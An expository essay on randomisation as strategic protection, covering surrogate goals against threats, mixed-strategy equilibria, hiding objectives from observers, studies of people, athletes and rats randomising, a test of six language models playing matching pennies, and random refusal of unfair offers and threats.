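In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann proposes a change that leaves the agent as willing to pay as before but makes a carried-out threat less harmful. Suppose Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Alice adds a surrogate goal to her objective, so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. Bob can then threaten to make the sphere instead. If negotiations break down and he makes it, Alice suffers a terrible loss by her new objective, but she stays alive.

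Baumann argues that the change should make threats neither more nor less profitable. If it made threats less profitable, as refusing to give in does, blackmailers might punish Alice to discourage such changes, and they would aim the punishment at her original goals. If it made threats more profitable, she would attract more of them.

This balance is hard to get right. Burning the shop costs the racketeer 3. If making a sphere cost him 1, extortion would become more attractive, and if it cost him 10, he would probably go back to threatening the shop. The price of platinum can change, and different blackmailers face different costs. Bob might also threaten both Alice's life and the sphere to put more pressure on her. Baumann suggests making Alice's loss grow with the size of the sphere, so that Bob can raise the stakes by threatening a bigger one.

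Bob also has to believe that Alice has adopted the surrogate goal. If he doesn't, he will threaten her life as before, which leaves her no worse off than if she hadn't adopted it. But once she has adopted it, she has a reason to keep it secret, because anyone who learns of it can use it against her. Baumann therefore thinks it would be easier for her to announce the change before making it, or for designers to build an AI system with a surrogate goal from the start.

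Multiple agents would also have to coordinate their surrogate goals. A threat to kill Alice puts pressure on her whole family, but if each relative has chosen a different surrogate goal, a threat to make her sphere puts pressure only on her. A blackmailer might then prefer the original threat. Baumann suggests that people with similar original goals should have similar surrogate goals, but doesn't know how they could agree on them or whether they would stick to the agreement.

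Yudkowsky objects that the new objective is unstable. Once Alice hates platinum spheres, she has the same reason to guard against threats to make them as she once had to guard against threats to her life. She might add another surrogate goal, or stop caring about spheres so that nobody would threaten to make one. He suggests choosing an event that would sometimes happen anyway and is easy to prevent, so that Alice would still have a reason to care about it without threats. Baumann suggests that Alice value keeping her new objective for its own sake, but he acknowledges that it is unclear how to build in this commitment without also blocking changes she might later have good reason to make.

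## When does acting at random protect an agent?

An agent can make its actions harder to predict without changing its objective, as the fugitive did by choosing a bridge at random. The best probabilities for its options are often unequal and depend mostly on what the opponent wants.

### Why the probabilities depend on the opponent

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had people play a version of matching pennies in which one prize could be much larger than the others. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, writes the game in a general form, with *k* for the size of that prize. Row wants to match Column, and Column wants to avoid a match. Row's payoff is listed first.

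| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | *k*, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Suppose Row plays Top with probability *p*. Column then expects *p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − *p* from Left and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from Right. If *p* is above 1/2, Column plays Right, and Row would rather play Bottom. If *p* is below 1/2, Column plays Left, and Row would rather play Top. So in equilibrium *p* must be 1/2, which makes Column indifferent between Left and Right.

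Column must likewise play Left with a probability *q* that makes Row indifferent. Row expects *kq* + (1 − *q*) from Top and *q* + 2(1 − *q*) from Bottom, and these are equal when *q* = 1/*k*.

| *k* | Row plays Top | Column plays Left | Row's expected payoff | Column's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1.875 | 1.5 |

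A bigger prize for Top doesn't change Row's equilibrium probabilities, because they depend only on Column's payoffs. It does change Column's probabilities, even though Column's own payoffs stay the same. Real players often play Top more as its prize grows, which makes them predictable. If Row plays Top 90% of the time when *k* is 8, Column can play Right every time and get 1.9, which reduces Row's payoff from 1.875 to 1.1.

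### Exploitability and the minimax theorem

If Column plays its best response, it gets the larger of 2 − *p* and 1 + *p*, which is |*p* − 1/2| more than its equilibrium payoff of 1.5. This gain measures how exploitable Row is. At *p* = 0.9, the gain is 0.4.

Column can gain without Row losing, however. Suppose *k* is 8 and Row plays Top only one time in eight. Column can then get 1.875 by playing Left, which is 0.375 more than in equilibrium. But Row gets 1.875, its equilibrium payoff, whether Column plays Left or Right. If Row instead plays its even mixture, Column can't gain anything, but it can reduce Row's payoff to 1.5, without reducing its own, by always playing Right.

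In two-player zero-sum games, one mixture does both jobs. John von Neumann proved this in 1928 with the minimax theorem. If *u*(*x*, *y*) is the first player's expected payoff when the players use mixed strategies *x* and *y*, then

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y).$$

The left side is the most the first player can get if it has to announce its mixture before the opponent chooses, and the right side is the most it can get if the opponent has to announce first. In matching pennies without mixing, the left side is −1 and the right side is 1, because whoever moves second wins. With mixing, both are 0. A player in a zero-sum game therefore loses nothing by revealing its probabilities, as long as they are optimal. If they aren't, the player can lose as much as the opponent can gain by exploiting them.

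### Why a learner needs randomness

Randomness also matters to a learner whose opponent controls its payoffs. Hartline proves that such an opponent can force any deterministic learner to have a regret of at least 1/2 per round.

The opponent can use the method that defeated follow the leader. It works out the learner's next action and makes it pay 0 and every other action pay 1, so the learner never earns anything. With *m* actions and *T* rounds, the payoffs of all the actions add up to *T*(*m* − 1), because only one action misses out in each round. The best action must have earned at least the average, so the learner's regret per round is at least

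$$\frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{T(m-1)}{m} = 1-\frac{1}{m}.$$

This is 1/2 with two actions and 0.9 with ten.

The opponent can't do this to a learner that chooses at random if the opponent has to set the payoffs before the draw. A learner that gives two actions equal chances has an expected payoff of 1/2, whichever action has a payoff of 0. The result therefore doesn't apply to exponential weights, or to a simpler method that Hartline describes, which gives each action a random head start and then always picks the action with the highest total. Over 10,000 rounds with two actions, the simpler method's expected regret is at most about 0.026 per round.

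The random head starts protect the learner because they usually separate the actions' totals. Without them, the opponent can keep two totals nearly level and change which action leads every round. In this example, the average head start equals about 76 rounds of the maximum payoff, so one round rarely changes the leader. An opponent who watches the learner could gradually infer the head starts, so in that case the learner should draw new ones every round.

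No-regret learning also gives a short proof of the minimax theorem. Suppose both players of a zero-sum game choose their mixtures with a no-regret algorithm, and each ends up with a regret of at most *r* per round. Let *A* be the first player's average payoff, and let *x̄* and *ȳ* be the players' average mixtures. Low regret for the first player gives the first line below, and low regret for the second gives the other:

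$$A \;\ge\; \max_x u(x,\bar y) - r \;\ge\; \min_y \max_x u(x,y) - r$$

$$A \;\le\; \min_y u(\bar x,y) + r \;\le\; \max_x \min_y u(x,y) + r$$

So the right side of the theorem exceeds the left by at most 2*r*, which shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. The right side can't be smaller than the left, because a player never does worse by moving second.

### When randomness doesn't help

Randomness protects an agent when the opponent gains by predicting its action and has to move before seeing it. If the opponent sees the action first, the proof about deterministic learners applies to random ones too, because the opponent can wait until the action is chosen and then set its reward to 0. Choosing a bridge at random won't save the fugitive if the pursuer can see which one he is approaching and get there in time.

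Randomness may also fail against an opponent who changes the agent's incentives. Suppose the racketeer has committed to burning the shop after a refusal. A shopkeeper who always pays loses 5, but one who tosses a coin to decide whether to pay expects to lose 27.5. The racketeer still expects to gain 1 from the coin toss, because it collects 5 half the time and spends 3 on the fire the other half. Only a higher chance of refusal would make the threat unprofitable.

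When two agents want the same thing, unpredictability hurts both. If two drivers meet on a narrow road and each tosses a coin to decide which way to swerve, they collide half the time. Both would be safer if one always swerved left and the other knew it.

### Calculated mixing and plain noise

Even when randomness helps, randomizing with the wrong probabilities can be worse than not randomizing. Suppose a museum has one guard and two rooms. A thief can steal something worth 4 from room A or something worth 1 from room B, but gets nothing from the room with the guard in it. The museum loses whatever the thief gains. If the guard is in room A with probability *g*, the thief expects 4(1 − *g*) from room A and *g* from room B. The guard does best at *g* = 0.8, where these are equal.

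| Guard's rule | Nights in room A | Thief's best target | Museum's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated mixture | 80% | Either room | 0.80 |
| Always room A | 100% | Room B | 1.00 |
| Calculated mixture, but a coin toss one night in five | 74% | Room A | 1.04 |
| Coin toss every night | 50% | Room A | 2.00 |

Tossing a coin every night makes the guard as unpredictable as possible, but the museum then loses 1.2 more per night than it would with the calculated mixture, and twice as much as it would with a guard who never leaves room A.

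A language model's temperature setting adds this kind of noise. Foster finds that raising it pushes a model's choices towards one half, which is right for Row but wrong for Column when *k* is above 2. With *k* at 8, a Column player who mixes evenly lets Row get 4.5 by always playing Top, up from 1.875 in equilibrium. Column still gets 1.5, so it doesn't lose from Row's gain here.

The airport and air marshal schedules mentioned earlier use calculated mixtures, while another approach makes a route as unpredictable as the job allows. In *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018), an agent has to visit certain places while an observer who knows its task tries to guess each step. The observer needs more guesses when the agent's path is more random, but a tight deadline limits detours. *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision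 Processes* (2021) instead sets a minimum for the agent's expected reward. Both methods treat unpredictability as a goal in itself, so they suit the museum only if the designer makes the reward reflect the difference between the rooms.

Inspections work in a similar way. In the software vendor's game, the vendor inspects 10% of the time and the customer cheats 20% of the time. If the customer's loss from getting caught doubles from 90 to 180, the vendor needs to inspect only about 5.3% of the time to make the customer indifferent between cheating and complying. The customer still cheats 20% of the time, because that figure depends on the vendor's payoffs. Halving the cost of an inspection from 1 to 0.5 would cut cheating to 10%. If the vendor can visibly commit to an inspection rate, the heavier penalty lets it deter all cheating with about half as many inspections. Foster cites similar models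 of tax audits, and of shops that hold sales at random so that rivals and shoppers can't anticipate their prices.

### Hiding an objective

Randomness can also stop an opponent from learning what an agent wants. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this in the early 1960s in reports to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, according to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015). In their model, two players repeat a zero-sum game, but only one of them knows the payoffs. The other has to infer them from the informed player's actions.

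*Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) adapts three of its examples. In the first, two possibilities are equally likely: the informed player gets 1 only when it plays Top and the opponent plays Left, or only when it plays Bottom and the opponent plays Right. It gets 0 otherwise.

If the informed player always plays its useful action, it expects 1/2 in the first round, while the opponent is still guessing. The opponent then knows which action to avoid, and the informed player gets nothing more. If the informed player ignores what it knows and chooses each action with equal probability, it expects 1/4 in every round, and the opponent learns nothing. Over ten rounds, it expects a total of 2.5 by hiding its objective and 0.5 by playing openly.

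If the payoffs of 1 are replaced by losses of 1, the informed player should act openly on what it knows. It can avoid every loss by playing the harmless action, whereas it would lose 1/4 a round by hiding its information. In other games, the informed player does best to reveal part of what it knows. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021) gives an example with two equally likely possibilities, in which the informed player begins by choosing at random between Up and Down. It plays Up with probability 1/4 if the first possibility is true and 3/4 if the second is. The opponent then lowers its probability for the first possibility from 1/2 to 1/4 if it sees Up, and raises it to 3/4 if it sees Down.

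Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers all these cases. Let *u*(*p*) be what the informed player can get per round by ignoring its knowledge when the opponent's belief is *p*. A lottery can split this belief into several others that average to *p*, and the value of the long game is the highest average of *u* that any such split achieves. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) shows that the informed player can guarantee the same kind of value whenever its payoff depends only on long-run behaviour, and that it needs to reveal information only once, at the start. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues find that if the payoffs change over time, the informed player should alternate between hiding and revealing information.

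Engineers face the same problem with inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates an agent's objective from its behaviour. *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) considers a radar that chooses the best response to each target within a limited budget. An adversary who records enough responses can work out which utility functions could explain them, and then jam the radar more effectively. The true function is always among these candidates, so the radar changes its responses until the true function only barely explains them, choosing the changes that lose the least utility.

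In simulations with 50 probes from the adversary, the radar lost more utility as masking increased, but a small loss was enough for substantial masking. The loss depended on the objective, with one utility function needing changes about ten times smaller than another for the same masking. In a version with noisy observations, the most extreme masking makes the radar respond identically to every probe and lose the most utility. These changes are calculated, not random, and Pattanayak and colleagues assume that the adversary doesn't know about them. By contrast, the guarantee for Aumann and Maschler's informed player holds even if the opponent knows the player's strategy.

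Adding noise may not hide an agent's objective. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) reports that for one family of noise-based methods, an observer recovers the objective equally well however much noise the agent adds. But *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found that people identified an agent's true objective less reliably when the agent deliberately tried to hide it.

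An agent that completely hides its preferences can become much less likely to satisfy them. *What Do Our Choices Say About Our Preferences?* (2020) studies an employer who sees candidates one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. Choosing purely at random reveals nothing about the employer's preferences, but with 100 candidates it cuts the chance of hiring the best one from about 37% to 1%.

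An agent with a reason to hide its objective might not randomise. In *Privacy Games*, Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan (2014) imagine a car insurer that offers a customer a coupon for either an eyewear shop or a car race, and raises the premium if it learns that the customer has bad eyesight or likes fast driving. If the customer dislikes revealing information, they may randomise, with a slight bias towards the coupon they want. But if they lose a fixed amount whenever the insurer guesses their type correctly, and the insurer knows what each coupon is worth to each type, at least one type of customer always makes the same choice. If the insurer doesn't know how much the customer values the coupon, customers who value it highly ask for the one they want and the rest ask for the other, so each customer's choice is deterministic but looks random to the insurer.

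It is harder to infer a person's preferences from their choices if they may be concealing them. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (2014) shows that if a person may also care about what their choices reveal, any behaviour is consistent with any preferences among the things they choose. An observer can learn about those preferences only by assuming more about how the person values privacy, for example that the value of privacy is simply added to the value of the thing chosen.

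## Can people and language models randomise well enough?

To be unpredictable, a player has to find the right probabilities and then make choices that fit them without following a pattern. People often get one or both steps wrong, and so do the language models researchers have tested.

### People in the laboratory

In Goeree and Holt's version of matching pennies, equilibrium requires Row to play Top half the time. But Foster notes that when Row's prize for Top, *k*, was 8, 96% of the people in their experiment chose Top. A Column player who expected this could gain by always choosing Right.

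In *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) found that people's choices in a variety of similar games differed systematically from equilibrium. They explained the data very well by assuming that players dislike risk and usually, but not always, choose the action that looks better to them.

A group's average play can also be closer to equilibrium than its members' individual play. Foster cites O'Neill's 1987 experiment, which Brown and Rosenthal re-examined in 1990, as part of a literature in which average frequencies often approach equilibrium but individual players depart from it. Suppose half the players in ordinary matching pennies show heads 70% of the time and the other half 30%. The group shows heads exactly half the time, but an opponent who knows each player's habit gains an average of 0.4 units a round from each player.

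A player who chooses each option with the right frequency can still be predictable if each choice depends on the last. Someone who switches between heads and tails after 60% of rounds plays heads half the time overall, but an opponent who always bets on a switch wins 60% of rounds. Student subjects tend to make this kind of mistake, according to *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023).

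People may randomise only when they think they need to. Kikumoto and Mayr (2019), in *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure*, ran five experiments in which a "fox" tried to make the same choice as a "rabbit". Most opponents were simulated, and each of these switched between two options at its own fixed rate, from 20% to 80% of the time, whatever the player did. Players adjusted their own switching to the opponent's rate after a win, but after a loss they adjusted to it much less and switched closer to half the time. Giving them 1 second instead of 0.3 to choose made no difference, so the loss probably didn't just distract them. Pairs of human players behaved similarly.

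Kikumoto and Mayr suggest that this combination lets people exploit a predictable opponent while remaining hard to predict. But an opponent who knew about it could concentrate on predicting the player's choices after wins.

### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

Professional athletes have more practice and larger incentives than students do. A tennis server chooses a direction, and the receiver tries to anticipate it. If the receiver randomises as the equilibrium requires, the server wins equally often with every direction, so comparing win rates across directions tests the receiver. We can test the server by checking whether each serve's direction is independent of the earlier ones.

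Walker and Wooders (2001) studied about 3,000 serves from ten men's matches and generally couldn't detect a difference between win rates for serves to the left and right. Gauriot and colleagues repeated the analysis with nearly 500,000 serves from over 3,000 matches. Their statistical test has a random element, so they ran it many times. It never rejected equal win rates for men's first serves at the usual 5% level, but it did in 45% of runs for women's. When they applied the test to O'Neill's laboratory data, it rejected equal win rates in every run, even though the data contained only 5,250 decisions.

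Among the women, the departures came from matches with lower-ranked receivers. Gauriot and colleagues think men may have more reason to learn to mix well, because the serve matters more in their game. Men win 64% of the points they serve, and women win 58%. Both men's and women's serves were partly predictable from their earlier serves, though higher-ranked men were less predictable than lower-ranked men.

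Professionals appear to randomise less well in more detailed analyses. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) examines ten of the best male servers, distinguishes three serve directions, and separates high-pressure points, such as those on which the server could lose the game, from the rest. It finds that win rates differ between directions and that players save their best serves for high-pressure points. In the 1980 Wimbledon final, for example, John McEnroe served to Björn Borg's forehand about half the time from the left side of the court, but only 20% of the time when he was down 30–40. By the end of the fourth-set tie-break, Borg was moving towards his backhand side before McEnroe served. Saving a serve isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because opponents may get better at returning it the more they see it.

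Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, also reject equal win rates for most of the elite players they studied, including Federer, Nadal and Djokovic. They allow for the score and for the possibility that repeating the last serve makes it more or less effective. They calculate that the server's best response to the receiver's current play would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%.

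Small gains on each point add up over a game. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62.3% of games instead of 50%. Even so, if all points were alike, Nadal would need to win about 71% of them instead of 59%, which is a lot to gain just by aiming differently. The estimate assumes that Djokovic wouldn't adapt, but Nadal's best response is to always serve in the same direction in a given situation, so Djokovic would eventually learn the pattern. Anderson and colleagues therefore don't recommend this strategy, but they calculate less predictable ones that would still significantly improve the servers' results. They attribute the players' mistakes mainly to wrong beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, rather than to an inability to work out the best serve.

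Penalty kicks fit equilibrium better. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, finds that professional footballers score equally often with each choice and that their choices don't depend on earlier ones. According to Gauriot and colleagues, the data cover 1,417 kicks, and only 2 of the 22 kickers scored at significantly different rates on the two sides. But they note that a kicker usually faces a different goalkeeper each time, which complicates the comparison, whereas a tennis player serves to the same opponent for hours. Anderson and colleagues report strong evidence against equilibrium in American football play-calling and in where baseball pitchers aim.

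Skill at randomising may not carry over to unfamiliar games. One study reported that professional footballers played equilibrium strategies in abstract laboratory games, but Levitt, List and Reiley couldn't replicate the result, and Wooders argued that the original data didn't support it.

### Rats that stop learning

Animals can choose almost at random under enough pressure. In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues, 2014), rats chose repeatedly between two ports while a computer tried to predict each choice from the earlier ones. A rat could get a reward only if the computer guessed wrong, so a rat choosing at random would be rewarded half the time.

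Some rats eventually got rewards in up to 60% of trials against the weakest of three computer predictors, so they had learned to anticipate its guesses. They couldn't outguess the strongest predictor, which combined many weak trends in a rat's past choices. Against it, the rats switched to nearly random choices and got a reward about 48% of the time.

To check whether these rats were still learning from rewards, Tervo and colleagues changed the task without warning. The sequence left-left-right now always earned a reward, while random choices earned one in only about 16% of trials. By the third session, rats that had faced the middle predictor were rewarded in 24% of trials, close to the rate for experienced rats. Rats that had faced the strongest predictor were rewarded in 14.5%, no better than chance. Ignoring feedback had protected them from prediction, but it also made them miss an easy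 pattern.

The switch seems to depend on noradrenaline, a chemical messenger, in a brain region that helps animals model their surroundings. When the researchers increased its release there, rats facing the middle predictor became more random and their reward rate rose from 41% to 48%. Suppressing its release in rats that had faced the strongest predictor let them find the hidden pattern again.

Aloor, Sit and colleagues found in *Behavioural and neural mechanisms for stochastic choices in mixed strategy games* that mice also learn to randomise almost optimally against an opponent that exploits patterns. Their brains still registered each reward, but the strength of the reward signal no longer predicted the next choice. Monkeys playing the same game used a similar random strategy.

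### Six language models play matching pennies

In November 2026, Foster tested whether language models, which pick each word partly at random, are well suited to mixed strategies. The test covered three open-weight models, which anyone can download (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning), and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash).

Each prompt described a single choice against "another participant" and listed what both players would earn in dollars for every outcome. No prompt included an instruction to randomise or to earn as much as possible, and no money changed hands. The actions had neutral names such as J and F, and Foster varied the letters and their order across 12 versions. Every reply came from a fresh conversation, so a model that mixes correctly should give different answers to the same prompt, in the right proportions.

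In one condition, the models could also request random numbers between 0 and 1. The table shows how the models played when they reasoned before answering. Its first three columns of figures are for the Row player when *k* is 8, where equilibrium requires playing Top half the time.

| Model | Chose Top, no tool | Chose Top, tool available | Used the tool | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, tool available |
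|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 55.0% | 98% | 25.8% | about 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 58.3% | 80% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 78.1% | 38% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4% | 73.7% | 55% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 99.0% | 1% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% | 52.8% | 92% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

Without the tool, all six models chose Top about as often as Goeree and Holt's subjects did. The last two columns show how much an opponent could gain over its own equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all prizes. Foster used half of a model's replies to each prompt to find the opponent's best action, then tested that action against the other half. With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero. Foster chose this measure after reading the replies. The simulated opponent knows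 exactly which prompt the model received, so a real opponent might gain less.

If Row always plays Top, Column can play Right and get 2 instead of 1.5, a gain of a third. Nemotron was even more exploitable because, as Column, it chose whichever action the prompt listed first in 95.5% of replies. An opponent playing Row who knew the order could get Row's big prize almost every time the prompt listed Left first.

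As with people, averages could hide this predictability. When *k* was 2, all six models nearly always picked the first action listed. Foster had listed each action first half the time, so the models chose Top in about half of their replies, as equilibrium requires. Gemma picked the first action in all 1,440 of its replies as Row.

### Knowing the mixture and playing it

The models often calculated the equilibrium probabilities but then settled on one action. In a sample of 68 replies that Foster read, all 16 from Gemma, all 12 from Qwen and all 20 from Haiku did this, and their calculations were nearly always correct. Some replies chose Right when playing as Column because it has the higher equilibrium probability. In one reply, Gemma described its equilibrium play as flipping a coin, but chose Top "since I have to pick one".

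This is somewhat reasonable, since both actions have the same expected payoff when the opponent plays its equilibrium mixed strategy. But if a model breaks the tie the same way each time, an opponent can learn to predict its choice.

As Row, Gemini usually predicted that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile, but as Column, it predicted that Row would try for the largest payoff, so it played Right. With *k* at 8, a Gemini model playing Row against another Gemini model would therefore get only about 1, compared with 1.875 in equilibrium.

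Foster used a task with no opponent to test whether the models could carry out a mixture when they didn't have to choose it themselves. The prompt told them to choose one letter with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%, and the other letter the rest of the time. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen chose the more likely letter in every reply, even when they were told to choose it only two times in three. The other two models each chose it in at least 98% of their replies.

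Showing the models their earlier choices improved the frequencies but introduced new patterns. When the stated probability was one half, five of the six models switched letters between consecutive choices 80% to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter, so an opponent who had seen the first nine choices could have predicted the tenth with certainty. A fair coin would produce an even split in only about 12 of 48 sequences.

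Random numbers almost completely solved this problem. To choose a letter with probability 1/4, a model can draw a number and choose that letter if the number is below 0.25. For every model, the average gap between the stated and actual frequencies fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less, which is about what chance alone would produce.

In the game, however, a model with the tool must still decide whether to randomise and which probability to use. Gemma used the tool in 98% of its decisions when *k* was 2 and neither action looked better, but in only 7% when *k* was higher, because it had already found a reason to prefer one action. Nemotron nearly always drew a number but often used the wrong probabilities. As Column with *k* at 8, it played Left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%, so an opponent who always played Top could average about 3.1 instead of 1.875.

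Other tests have also found that models can know the right mixture but fail to play it. In Yang and Zhang's *Failure to Mix* (2025), models worked out the correct strategy for another asymmetric version of matching pennies but didn't follow it. When the researchers framed nearly the same problem differently, the models were much less likely to look for an equilibrium. They tried to guess what the opponent was thinking, and their choices became erratic. Foster also cites Silva (2025), who found that models could state the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors but not play it, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), whose models settled on the same action nearly every time in matching pennies.

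The training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant may make language models worse at randomising. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) compares models before and after this training and finds that afterwards they are generally less random and easier to beat for an opponent who knows their strategy.

### When many users rely on the same model

Suppose 100 museums like the one described earlier all ask the same model where to put their guard, and it always answers room A. A thief who discovers this at one museum can rob room B at all the others. If each museum had picked a room independently using the calculated mixture, seeing where one guard stood would not have helped the thief predict where the others were.

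Foster measured how often two separate copies of a model would make the same choice. When playing Row with *k* at 8, the copies agreed 90% to 99% of the time without random numbers, compared with 50% in equilibrium. With a random number tool available, agreement fell to about 50% for Haiku, Luna and Nemotron, but stayed at 98% for Gemma.

People's choices can be just as alike. If 96% of people choose Top, two picked at random will agree about 92% of the time. But a widely used model is easier for an opponent to study, because the opponent can learn from its encounters with all of the model's users, and wider adoption leads to more encounters. Nobody has yet shown that opponents do this in practice, and a model's habits may change from one prompt or setting to another.

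Foster suggests that users who know the right probabilities should give the model those probabilities and a source of random numbers. If the model must choose the probabilities itself, users can check how often it picks each action before relying on it, although finding a bias doesn't correct it.

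## Can refusing at random make threats and unfair offers unprofitable?

The fugitive and the museum guard choose at random so that an opponent can't predict their next action. Randomness can also help against an opponent who wants a better deal, by changing what that opponent can expect to gain. Yudkowsky suggests that a responder in the ultimatum game should accept unfair offers only some of the time, just rarely enough to make them unprofitable for the proposer.

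### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

Let *F* be the proposer's fair share. The responder always accepts an offer that leaves the proposer with *F* or less. If the proposer tries to keep a larger amount *x*, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below *F*/*x*, so the proposer gets slightly less than *x* × *F*/*x* = *F* on average.

Suppose there are 12 units and an equal split is fair, so *F* is 6. If the proposer keeps 7 and offers 5, the responder accepts slightly less than 6/7 of the time, and the proposer expects slightly less than 6. Yudkowsky wants greedier offers to earn a little less still, and suggests raising the fraction to the power 1.01:

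$$p = \left(\frac{F}{x}\right)^{1.01}$$

| Proposer keeps : offers | Chance that the responder accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 : 6 | 100% | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 7 : 5 | 85.6% | 5.99 | 4.28 |
| 8 : 4 | 74.8% | 5.98 | 2.99 |
| 9 : 3 | 66.4% | 5.98 | 1.99 |
| 10 : 2 | 59.7% | 5.97 | 1.19 |
| 11 : 1 | 54.2% | 5.96 | 0.54 |

A responder who always accepts would get more from each of these unfair offers, but a selfish proposer who knows the responder will always accept will offer only 1. A responder who always refuses less than 6 will get 6 from the same proposer. A responder who follows Yudkowsky's rule will also get 6, and will still get something from proposers who make unfair offers anyway.

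This is useful when two players honestly disagree about what is fair. If the responder thinks it should get 6 and the proposer thinks 5.99, strict refusal leaves both with nothing. Under Yudkowsky's rule, they reach a deal 99.8% of the time.

Yudkowsky first described a version without randomness in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). In it, an agent may accept less than its fair share only if the deal also gives the other side less than *its* fair share. A commenter suggested using randomness to create such deals. Suppose 12 each is fair, both get 8 if talks fail, and the other side insists on 13 for itself and 11 for the agent. If the agent accepts 80% of the time, it expects 10.4 and the other side expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, so the other side gains nothing by insisting.

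At exactly 80%, though, the other side loses nothing by insisting. Another commenter imagined "pirates", who choose whatever is worst for the other player when their own payoff is the same either way. Accepting slightly less than 80% of the time gives even pirates a reason to be fair.

Such a small margin doesn't protect responders if some of them refuse less often than others. Suppose that responders follow the probabilities in the table, except for 1% who accept everything, and that proposers can't tell who those are. Offering 5 then brings a proposer slightly more than 6 on average, so the other responders have to refuse more often. Yudkowsky suggests that this may be why real people refuse low offers more often than his rule would.

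A proposer can use the same rule against the stubborn responder who rejects anything below 11. If it offers 11 slightly less than 6/11 of the time and a lower amount otherwise, the responder expects slightly less than 6 and gains nothing by being stubborn. The proposer loses almost half of the 1 unit it would get by always offering 11.

### From unfair offers to threats

A victim can also make threats unprofitable by refusing at random. Suppose a threatener demands *d*, carrying out the threat would cost it *c*, and it always does so after a refusal. If the victim gives in with probability *g*, the threatener expects

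$$g\,d - (1-g)\,c,$$

which is positive only if *g* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *d*). The racketeer demands 5 from the shopkeeper and would spend 3 on burning the shop, so this limit is 3/8. The shopkeeper who tossed a coin gave in too often, and would have to refuse at least 62.5% of the time.

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, also by Baumann, gives an example with higher stakes. One player can press a button that destroys the other's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to itself, and demands $1,000 not to press it. The threat is unprofitable on average if the other player pays no more than one time in three (500/1,500).

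| How often the victim pays | Threatener's expected gain | Victim's expected loss once threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Always | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One time in three | 0 | $7,000 |
| 30% of the time | −$50 | $7,300 |
| Never | −$500 | $10,000 |

If random refusal deters the threat, the victim loses nothing. If someone makes the threat anyway, a victim who pays one time in three loses on average seven times as much as one who always pays. A surrogate goal is meant to make a carried-out threat less harmful, but random refusal leaves the harm unchanged.

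The victim can give in more often without making a threat profitable when carrying it out would hurt the threatener more. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If neither swerves, both lose 100. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each an expected 2. If one driver insists on going straight, the other can swerve 97% of the time and the stubborn driver will still expect less than that, 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85. The driver who usually swerves expects to lose 3.97, compared with 100 by never swerving.

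Being able to retaliate has a similar effect. In Baumann's example, suppose the victim also has a button that destroys $2,000 of the threatener's money and $1,000 of the victim's own. If the victim is certain to press it when the threat is carried out, carrying out the threat costs the threatener $2,500 and the victim $11,000 in total. The victim can then pay up to 71% of the time without making the threat profitable. At that rate, the victim's expected loss if threatened is about $3,860, down from $7,000.

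Random refusal can't deter someone who would benefit from carrying out the threat. When a bank warns a borrower that it will repossess a house, it would usually rather have the house than get neither the house nor the payments. Its cost *c* is negative, so it would repossess however often borrowers refused to pay.

### Threats that leave something to chance

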